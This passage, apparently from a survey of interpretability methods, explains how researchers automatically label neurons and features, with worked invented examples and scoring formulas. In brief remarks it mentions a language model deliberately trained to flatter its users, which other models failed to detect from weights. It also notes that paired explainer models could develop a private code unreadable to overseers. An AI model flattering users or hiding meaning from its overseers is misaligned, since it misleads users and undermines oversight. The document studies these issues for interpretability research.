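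The change in wording can matter more than the change in score. Beam search labelled one neuron "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the neuron is inactive on ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such ball pits, so it can't test this. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but implies that the neuron is active on them.

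Both searches took over an hour and a half per neuron on Broden. Faster versions of beam search, which estimate the scores of most formulas instead of computing them, took about two minutes.

Later work has also reduced the need for hand annotation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model to mark the pixels for any list of concepts a user types in. It searches for formulas separately in five ranges of activation. In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with human ones. The user can add concepts and run the search again, but each pixel gets whichever concept on the current list seems most likely. Something missing from the list can therefore be mislabelled as a similar concept before the search starts.

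### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, did without annotated images altogether. Their method needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP turns each image and each word into a list of numbers, and multiplying the two lists together gives a measure of how well the word fits the image. The researchers then record the neuron's average activation on each image and choose the word with the highest value of

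score = log P(word | the neuron's top images) − log P(word).

The first term is high if CLIP scores the word as a good description of the 100 images that activate the neuron most. The second term measures how well the word fits the top images of the layer's neurons in general, so subtracting it penalises words that would suit almost any neuron.

The choice of formula greatly affects how often the chosen label is right. Oikarinen and Weng compared formulas on the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. When the list consisted of the class names, this score picked the right one for 95% of neurons, while cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, did so for 16%.

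The list of concepts matters just as much. The researchers changed only the list, keeping the same neurons, images and formula, and measured how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 with the class names themselves. Nobody has an equivalent of the class names for hidden neurons, so the 95% is weak evidence of how often their labels are right.

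CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor. Network Dissection took more than four hours, and Compositional Explanations took far more than 14 hours. Because CLIP-Dissect doesn't take its words from image annotations, it can also name things that the images don't show. Using a collection of small pictures that contained no dogs, it found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed output neurons.

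In early layers, CLIP-Dissect tends to name an object when a simpler property would describe the neuron. It chose "zebra" for a neuron that probably responds to stripes, and "underwater" for one that probably responds to blue. It entirely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. It also averages each activation map, which discards information about where in the image the neuron is active. Its labels depend on what CLIP has learned, which may be too little for specialised images such as those in astronomy.

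### INVERT

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, used annotated images again, but they needed only to know which concepts each image shows, not where. Their method, INVERT, has no activation threshold. It scores a concept by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen image without it:

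AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher / all pairs.

Suppose three pictures of dogs have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and two other pictures have activations of 2 and 0. Pairing each dog picture with each of the others gives six pairs. The dog picture has the higher activation in all but one (1 against 2), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A neuron unrelated to dogs would score about 0.5. INVERT can also build formulas by beam search. The search takes less compute than in Mu and Andreas's method because each image has one value per concept instead of thousands of pixels.

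INVERT found the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three image classifiers, while Network Dissection found it for about 19%. The comparison put Network Dissection at a disadvantage, because it needs outlines of objects and was given only rectangles drawn around them.

When a concept is rare, a neuron can have a high AUC and still rank many wrong pictures above the right ones. The image set that Bykov and colleagues mostly used has 50,000 pictures, with 50 for each class. At an AUC of 0.99, about 500 pictures from other classes rank above an average picture of the class, ten times as many as the class contains. Oikarinen and colleagues later found that AUC fails basic checks on scoring methods, and they advise against relying on it alone.

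AUC also favours narrow labels. One neuron's best formula was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3% of the images. When the researchers required a label to cover at least 1%, the search returned "public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car", with an AUC of 0.82. We can't tell from the data alone which description is better.

AUC and IoU also don't always agree. For one neuron, "car" had the highest IoU, but "ocean" had the highest AUC and an IoU of zero. Ocean scenes were still among the images with the highest average activation. An average can be high without any single region reaching the top 0.5%, which may explain the difference.

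INVERT also reports a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference in the neuron's activation between images with and without the concept if the neuron were unrelated to it. This is useful for rejecting a label that someone proposed in advance. It is weaker evidence for a label chosen by searching the list, because about 74 of the 1,473 concepts would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

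*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) later compared labelling methods by generating images of each label and checking whether they activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. For 50 neurons in a ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.96 for INVERT's labels, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.44 for MILAN's. MILAN writes captions for a neuron's top examples. The test may favour INVERT, which also uses AUC to select its labels.

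### A neuron as a weighted sum

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both choose a label from a neuron's highest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a neuron's influence this leaves out. They set each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images with the highest activations accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total influence. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

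The top images still matter more than others, especially in later layers, where the top 10% accounted for 39% of the total. The measure also sums changes of any size in either direction, so thousands of tiny effects can add up to more than a few decisive ones. Even so, a label that fits only the top 100 images leaves most of what the neuron does unexplained.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron by a sum that predicts its activation on any image, such as

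predicted activation = 3 × P(dog) + 2 × P(cat),

where P(dog) is the probability that the image shows a dog. A picture that certainly shows a dog and no cat gets 3, a cat alone gets 2, and a picture with a 50% chance of showing a dog and no chance of a cat gets 1.5. They find the concepts and weights as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of every concept in every image, either from existing labels or with SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP.
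2. On 70% of the images, fit a weight for every concept at once. The fit minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Start again with an empty sum. Try the ten concepts with the largest weights and add the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and actual activations on another 10% of the images.
4. Repeat until the best addition raises the correlation by less than 0.02 or the sum has ten concepts. The remaining 20% of the images are for testing.

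This takes about four seconds per neuron, after a one-time half hour to run the images through SigLIP. Sums for ResNet-50 had 4.7 concepts on average. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The sum included both, whereas labels based on the top images covered only the snow.

On the test images, predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.12 for Network Dissection's. Some of this gap is expected, because the older methods used only one concept per neuron. A correlation of 0.38 means the sums explain only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the rest has no simple description.

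A sum can't express every combination. The example above predicts 5 for a picture of a dog and a cat, so it would be wrong for a neuron that responds equally to a dog, a cat, or both together. Labeling a neuron that responds to dogs only when they are in snow would require a separate "dog in snow" entry on the list.

A longer list doesn't always help. The average correlation was 0.38 with a list of 8,438 class names, Broden concepts and common nouns. It was 0.36 with the 20,000 most common English words, which lack many of the precise terms needed to describe the images, and 0.34 with the 1,000 class names alone.

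### When the right concept is missing

Suppose a researcher applies this approach to the invented temperature neuron, using 1,000 sentences of which 40 activate it.

| Concept (invented) | Sentences that fit | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated temperature | 44 | 38 | 0.83 |
| Hot or cold weather | 60 | 20 | 0.25 |
| The word "temperature" | 15 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Number with a unit | 200 | 39 | 0.19 |
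| Recipe | 100 | 18 | 0.15 |

If "stated temperature" is on the list, it has the highest score by a wide margin. If it isn't, the label becomes "hot or cold weather", with an IoU of 0.25. That is six times Network Dissection's cut-off and about four times the average that Mu and Andreas found for single concepts, so a reader couldn't tell from the score that anything is wrong.

Formulas can hide the gap even better. "(Hot or cold weather OR recipe) AND number with a unit" might fit 75 sentences, 37 of which activate the neuron, for an IoU of 0.47. The neuron then appears to respond to two separate topics, cooking and weather, when it really responds to one concept that isn't on the list. The formula would also wrongly predict a response to "Add 200 g of flour" and none to a patient's temperature of 39 °C.

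Mu and Andreas found a real case of this. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated things. From the images, the neuron appeared to respond to vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. Of the 88 neurons whose formulas they judged meaningful, 28 were of this kind, each with a visual theme that the words didn't reveal.

Bykov and colleagues show that adding to the list of concepts can change a neuron's label. INVERT had labelled a neuron in an image classifier "African chameleon". When the researchers added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron was also one of the three with the strongest connections to the class "carton", so the original label would have hidden a likely source of errors. However, the researchers knew what to add because earlier work had led them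 to suspect that such classifiers respond to Chinese watermarks.

Even a complete list of yes-or-no concepts couldn't fully describe the temperature neuron. "Stated temperature" is equally true of 5 °C and 240 °C, so a formula can't express that the activation rises with temperature, and a weighted sum would predict the same activation for both. To test for this rise, the researcher would have to add the number of degrees to the list.

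Adding the closest alternatives to the list and running the search again is therefore a useful check before accepting a label. For "hot or cold weather", these would include stated temperatures, other measurements and weather without temperatures. The top examples can suggest further candidates, especially if they share a feature that no entry describes. Published labels should come with the list they were chosen from, since the best match among 1,105 concepts may not accurately describe what the neuron responds to.

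## Letting a language model write the label

A language model can name a concept that isn't on a predefined list. In the simplest version, researchers collect a neuron's top examples, mark where the neuron is active in each one, and ask the model what the marked parts have in common. They call this model the explainer. For the neuron that Mu and Andreas's search described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", an explainer could write "vertical rails".

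An explainer returns a single phrase with no record of the alternatives, and it may return a different phrase on another run. Network Dissection scores every concept on its list, so a reader can see how close the runner-up came. Later methods address these drawbacks by scoring many candidate labels or by having the explainer test its own labels.

### Captions for image neurons

Evan Hernandez, Jacob Andreas and colleagues brought this approach to image networks in 2022 with a system called MILAN. For each of a large set of neurons, they showed people the image regions that activated it most and asked them to describe what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on these descriptions to describe new neurons.

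A captioning model tends to prefer safe, general phrases. MILAN corrects for this by choosing the description d with the highest value of

score = log P(d | the neuron's top regions) − λ log P(d),

where P(d) is how common the description is in general and λ sets the size of the penalty for common ones. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 for some invented neuron and "dog ears" a probability of 0.06. If their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.001, and λ is 0.2, the scores are −1.70 and −1.43. "Dog ears" wins even though the captioning model considered it less likely. CLIP-Dissect has a very similar formula but chooses from a list of words.

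MILAN scored low in the CoSy comparison because images generated from its labels activated the neurons slightly less than ordinary photographs did. A fluent description can therefore be a worse label than a single word from a list.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4 received each passage as a list of tokens with their activations, scaled from 0 to 10. For the invented temperature neuron, one passage might be "Bake 0, the 0, loaf 0, at 1, 230 9, °C 10". GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responded to.

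The same team scored each label by simulation. GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations from the label, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real ones. Just over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people, although more capable models wrote labels with higher average scores. Huang and colleagues later found many errors even among the highest-scoring labels.

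A label may score low because the explainer missed something simple, because the neuron is polysemantic, or because it responds to something people have no word for. Even a high-scoring label is only an input label, so it doesn't describe the neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A neuron that is active on full stops, for example, might make the next word start with a capital letter or help the network count sentences.

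The team raised scores by revising labels with counterexamples. They asked GPT-4 for text that might contradict a neuron's label, ran this text through GPT-2 to get the neuron's real activations, and had GPT-4 revise the label to fit the results. The new text adds information that the top-activating examples lack.

For example, an explainer given only the top recipes and weather reports for the invented temperature neuron might write the label "any number with a unit". If asked for possible counterexamples, it could suggest "The parcel weighs 20 kg" and "The film lasts 95 minutes". The (invented) activations are 0.1 and 0.0, far below the threshold of 1.0, so the explainer changes the label to "stated temperatures". This only works if the explainer suggests the right counterexamples. If it had suggested only sentences without numbers, the neuron would have stayed inactive on all of them,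 and the explainer would have had no reason to change the label.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Choi and colleagues, at the nonprofit lab Transluce, generated many labels for each neuron and kept the one that scored best. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Choi and colleagues also stopped listing a number beside every token, because explainers found that format hard to use, and put double curly brackets around the most active tokens instead. Their method has five steps:

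1. Split a large collection of chatbot conversations and web text into three equal parts, and find each neuron's top examples in the first part.
2. Show the explainer 10 to 20 of these examples, along with one solved example from another neuron. Repeat this with different selections to get 50 candidate labels.
3. Score each candidate on 20 top examples and five random passages from the second part. The score is the correlation between the activations predicted from the label and the real ones.
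4. Keep the candidate with the highest score.
5. Fine-tune the explainer on the winning labels for 2,000 neurons, so that it learns to write labels of this kind.

To label the whole model, they drew 25 candidates from the fine-tuned explainer and again kept the best. They did this separately for positive and negative activations, which gave two labels per neuron. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron had strongly negative activations on texts about Portland and Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States, and strongly positive ones on texts that mentioned the east coast or the eastern Sierra. Labeling cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total.

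One neuron in the last layer shows why it is risky to generate only one label. Its top examples included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, a Russian answer about datasets and an Italian sentence about black holes. Three of the five candidate labels described subject matter: technical terms, official documentation, and mentions of stability or reliability. They scored between 0.01 and 0.08. A fourth label, about certain capital letters, scored 0.28. The neuron responded to spelling, and the best label, which scored 0.86, listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ".

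The final labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels that people wrote for a sample of the same neurons. This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's finding that people did better than GPT-4. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the automatic label scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, although the two labels were very similar. But the automatic labels had an advantage, because the method had selected each of them, unlike the human labels, for its score on this kind of test.

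Selecting by score also carries over any weakness in the scoring examples, which are all top examples apart from the five random passages. If the 20 top examples for the invented temperature neuron were all recipes, "oven temperatures" could score as well as "stated temperatures" or better. Drawing more candidates wouldn't help, because the scores would not show which of the two labels was right. Choi and colleagues say that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their labels may not describe.

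Fine-tuning made a much smaller explainer possible. Choi and colleagues trained a second explainer, based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself, on the winning labels for 8,000 neurons. Its labels scored higher than those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini that had produced its training data.

### Several labels for the same unit

Neuronpedia, a website that collects labels for units in openly available models, often lists more than one label for the same unit. Three of its entries concern temperature. Each is for a sparse autoencoder feature, although it includes a label that begins "This neuron".

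Neuronpedia lists labels from three explainers for a feature in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to temperature and its variations". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's label covered the word "temperature" and related thermal concepts, while Claude Haiku 4.5's covered only the word in scientific and technical contexts. All three explainers received tokens paired with activations, as in OpenAI's method.

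The labels in the other two entries differ more. For one feature, Neuronpedia gives both "temperature" and a much longer label about numerical settings for a process, including pressure and flow rate. For the other, it gives "Sudden changes" and a label about specific temperatures and rises or falls in temperature. In each pair, a single sentence that fits only one of the labels could distinguish between them.

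| One label | Another label | Sentence that separates them (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "temperature" in scientific and technical contexts | The word "temperature" and related thermal concepts | The ice melted in the afternoon sun. |
| Temperature | Numerical settings for a process | Keep the pressure at 3 bar. |
| Sudden changes | Specific temperatures and temperature changes | Store the vaccine at 4 °C. |

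In each row, only the second label predicts a response. A researcher searching the site for features related to pressure would find the second feature under only one of its labels. A researcher searching for temperature might never find the third feature if its only label were "Sudden changes."

Disagreement between labels suggests what to test. Agreement is weaker evidence, since explainers given the same top examples can make the same mistake.

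### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer that can run the network can test such differences itself. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, sees the results and decides what to do next. In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built a benchmark called FIND to measure how well agents can work out what a function does by testing it. The agent can feed inputs to a hidden function and see the outputs, but not how the function works. Some functions process numbers or text, and others imitate neurons. Because the researchers wrote the functions, they could compare the agent's description with the correct answer. Agents tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, such as a range of inputs that the function handled differently.

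Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues applied the idea to image networks in 2024 with MAIA, an agent built on a model that can process images and text. MAIA can find a neuron's top photographs, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure how the neuron responds. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, for example, it can replace the grass with sand and check whether the neuron still responds. The researchers tested it on artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were already known. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts who could run the same kinds of experiments.

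*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes *FeatureExplainer*, a similar agent for language models, tested mainly on sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The agent starts with one or more possible labels, often based on top examples. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, and runs them all through the model. It then calculates seven scores, some for how well the label separates active from inactive texts and others for how coherent the label is. It proposes revisions based on each label's weakest scores and tests those too. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best label stays the same and no new counterexamples appear.

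For one feature, the one-pass label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in texts about technology and troubleshooting. All four revised labels mentioned informal French, which the first label had missed. For another feature, no label was clearly best after revision. Some labels described code and equations, while others described medical research. The agent reported that the feature was polysemantic instead of choosing one label.

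The overall results are harder to interpret because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-pass label for each feature with up to four revised labels and counted how often any revised label ranked first.

| Explainer | Features | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

If all five labels were equally good and ranked at random, one of the four revised labels would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to this, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say most of the improvement appeared in the first one or two rounds, when the comparison included fewer revised labels. That is better evidence that revision helps, but a fairer test would compare only the original and final labels, on new texts.

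The tests also depend on which controls the agent writes. Suppose it tests the label "oven temperatures" on the invented temperature neuron.

| Sentence (invented) | Purpose | Activation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Preheat the oven to 200 °C. | Fits the label | 5.9 |
| Roast the carrots at 210 °C. | Fits the label | 6.0 |
| Preheat the oven for 20 minutes. | Control | 0.1 |
| Roast 200 g of carrots. | Control | 0.2 |
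| Store the vaccine at 4 °C. | Harder control | 2.0 |

The first four sentences are well matched, and the label predicts all of them correctly. With 12 sentences like the first two and 12 controls like the next two, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 1. Only the vaccine sentence shows that the label is too narrow. An agent is more likely to write such a control if it is comparing "oven temperatures" with a broader label, so it helps to consider several labels at once instead of improving one at a time.

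Most of these results concern features, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used the agent on individual MLP neurons in transformers with few non-zero weights. Such networks differ from ordinary language models, so the method may not work as well on a neuron in Llama.

### Whether choosing experiments helps

More freedom does not necessarily produce better answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a one-pass method on larger parts of language models, namely attention heads (the units of a layer's attention part) and whole MLP layers. The parts belonged to circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. One of the six tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

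The agent used Claude Opus 4.1. In each round it looked at the latest results, wrote three to five possible explanations and chose its next experiments. It could check which tokens an attention head drew on, which words a component's output favoured, and what happened when that output was replaced with the one from a different sentence. For example, to test whether one head was specific to giving, it tried a sentence in which one person talked to another. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

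In the one-pass version, Claude received results from the same kinds of experiments all at once and could not ask for more. GPT-5 then judged whether each explanation matched the one that human researchers had published. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version, so letting the model choose the experiments brought no clear gain on this test. Because both versions had experimental results, the comparison doesn't measure whether the experiments themselves help.

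The test has a serious weakness. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude had memorised the published answer to at least one task, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A model that can already recall the answer has little to gain from 14 tool calls, so memorisation could hide a real advantage of running experiments.

The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a more accurate description would get a lower score for disagreeing with the published one.

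*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Each program gives the correct role of each component in its transformer, and these answers do not appear in well-known papers.

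The HyVE agent forms a hypothesis about each component, tests it by intervening in the network, and tries again if the results contradict it. It then assigns each component one of five general roles and describes what the component does in the task. Two language models rated each description from 0 to 1, and the researchers used the lower rating as the score.

| Model running the agent | Correct role | Description score | Code that ran without errors |
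|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% |

All four models chose the correct role more than 44% of the time, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common role, but the best description score was only 0.59. The stronger models usually started with ideas that fitted what they had observed. They more often went wrong later, in ways that better reasoning about top examples would not fix: a test covered only part of an idea, the code failed, or the agent ran out of attempts before settling the question.

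Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the ten components, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. This result is encouraging because nobody designed the circuit, but it is a single case, and published work on the circuit may have helped the two explaining models.

Neither study tested single neurons. A neuron's input label is in some ways easier to check than a component's role, because an agent can write a sentence and read off one number. Memorisation is a problem for neurons too, because an agent could repeat a label it has seen on a public website, and a comparison with that label would count this as a success.

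### Models that describe internals directly

Some recent methods give a language model the network's internal numbers instead of the top examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic used to examine its Claude models. The method trains two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that represents one token at one layer and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the original numbers from this text alone.

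Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared error when always guessing the mean).

A value of 0 means that the text does not help, and 1 means perfect recovery. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score does not show that the text is true or even readable, since the two models could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

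The researchers tested one description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. They replaced the rabbit and related words with a mouse and words to match, then used the reconstructor to turn the edited text back into numbers. When they pushed the model's activations in the resulting direction, it ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

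The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

This method describes thousands of numbers at one point in one text, so it doesn't produce neuron labels, which describe a single number across all texts. A description that mentions an oven at 230 °C could suggest which texts to try on the temperature neuron, but it would not show that this neuron carries the information.

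Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, come closer, because their method labels one sparse autoencoder feature at a time. The researchers add the feature's direction to the activations of a language model that has been asked to explain it:

new activations = old activations + α × average size of the old activations × direction,

where the direction has a length of 1 and α sets how strong the addition is. They then train the later layers of the model to write the feature's label. After training, the model can label new features without running any text through the network to find top examples.

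The results depend heavily on the model's size and the layer. Meng and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the new labels agreed with existing ones from Neuronpedia. For a general sample of features, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 reached 52% agreement at layer 16 but at most 27% at layer 53. The 1-billion-parameter version reached between 4% and 20%, depending on the layer and the amount of training data.

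Meng and colleagues argue that labels based on top examples can be superficial, and that their method avoids this by using the feature's direction. But they trained the model on labels from Neuronpedia, which explainers had written from top examples. They filtered out weak labels, but if the remaining ones were systematically too narrow, the model would learn to write narrow labels too, and these would score well on a test of agreement with Neuronpedia. That agreement therefore can't show whether the new labels are better than the old ones.

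An MLP neuron also has a direction, which is the set of numbers it adds to a token's list when it is active. Researchers could try the same method on neurons, but the results for features don't show how well it would work on them. A neuron's direction describes its effect on later layers, which can differ from what activates it.

The most direct approach is to give a language model the weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network and asked which game the network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra could not run code or use the network. It correctly named all four games it was tested on, including Breakout, with a stated confidence of 99%. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, which identified the three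 games for which it finished an answer.

This task was easier than it sounds because the network received a grid with labelled channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to map how strongly the first layer responded to each square. In Breakout, the weights for the player channel formed a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Goedecke argues that a person could recognise at least three of the games from such maps.

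Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra read raw weights without tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights, and wrote code to analyse the weights in the experiments on language models. This way, it found every attention head that copied earlier text in three small language models, with no false positives. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, considers this the strongest part of that experiment because the researchers could check the answer by measurement, but notes that Astra used an already published technique. Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from weights alone which of two language models had been trained to flatter its users.

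None of these experiments examined what a single neuron responds to. The number of weights may not be the main obstacle, since a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights of its own, fewer than the game network has. But each weight in the game network's first layer belonged to a known square and a named kind of object, while the weights of a neuron deep inside a language model apply to numbers without such labels. A reader would first have to work out what those numbers represent.

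## Scoring the label against recorded activations

Any label, whether it comes from a fixed list or from a language model, predicts which inputs activate the neuron and which don't. To score the label, researchers compare these predictions with recorded activations. In some published methods, paid raters look at photographs; in others, a program counts pixels or a language model guesses the neuron's activations. Despite these differences, Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 of these methods share one form, which makes them directly comparable.

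Each method needs two lists of the same length. One contains the neuron's activation on every input. The other records whether each input fits the label, with a 1 for yes, a 0 for no, or a number in between when raters disagree or a model's prediction is uncertain. A formula turns the two lists into a single score, and a badly chosen formula can give a poor label an excellent score. The methods differ in which formula they use, which inputs they include, who or what decides whether an input fits, and whether each entry covers a whole image or passage, or just one pixel or token.

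### The main formulas

Recall, precision, F1 and IoU treat each input as either active or inactive, so the researcher first has to set a threshold. If A is the number of active inputs, L is the number that fit the label, and B is the number that do both, then

recall = B / A

precision = B / L

F1 = 2B / (A + L)

IoU = B / (A + L − B).

Correlation can use the activations as they are. If aᵢ is the activation on input i, cᵢ is that input's entry in the other list, and ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, then

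correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²).

The result is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

Suppose the invented temperature neuron is active on 200 of 100,000 passages. The table compares three labels for it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the correlation here treats every activation as 1 (active) or 0 (inactive).

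| Invented case | Oven temperature | Stated temperature | Number with a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that fit | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Of these, active | 58 | 150 | 190 |
| Recall | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| IoU | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% |

"Number with a unit" has the highest recall, but the neuron is inactive on 94% of the passages that fit this label. "Oven temperature" has the highest precision but misses 71% of the passages that activate the neuron. "Stated temperature" has the highest F1, IoU and correlation.

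Accuracy, the share of passages on which the label's prediction is right, is almost useless here. The neuron is inactive on 99.8% of passages, so a label that fits no passage would be 99.8% accurate, the same as the label "stated temperature".

F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). An F1 of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.43 are therefore the same result on two scales. When activations are 1 or 0 and both the label and the neuron's activity are rare, the correlation between them is close to the square root of precision times recall. For "stated temperature", this gives √(0.50 × 0.75) ≈ 0.61.

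Unlike F1 and IoU, correlation can also measure how well a label predicts the strength of a neuron's activations. For example, a neuron might have activations of 2, 4 and 6 on three passages that state temperatures, and 0 on seven that don't. The label "stated temperature" fits exactly the three active passages, so its F1 is 1. Its correlation with the activations is only 0.90, because it predicts the same value for all three. A description that also predicted the rise from 2 to 6 correctly would have a correlation of 1.

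### Having a language model predict the activations

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation to score GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure, which uses three models. The subject model contains the neuron, the explainer writes the label, and the simulator is given only the label and a new passage and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. Each prediction is the average of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

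The next table shows how this works for two labels on one invented passage.

| Invented activations | Bake | the | loaf | at | 230 | °C | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "stated temperatures" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "words about baking" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.54 |

The per-token score can distinguish the two labels here because it depends on where in the passage the neuron is active. A score with one entry per passage couldn't, because both labels fit the passage as a whole. The per-token score does not depend on the overall size of the predictions. If the simulator had predicted 4 instead of 8 for the last two tokens, the correlation would still be 0.99.

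A correlation doesn't reveal whether the errors in the predictions matter to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and measured how much its predictions of the next token changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with the neuron's average activation).

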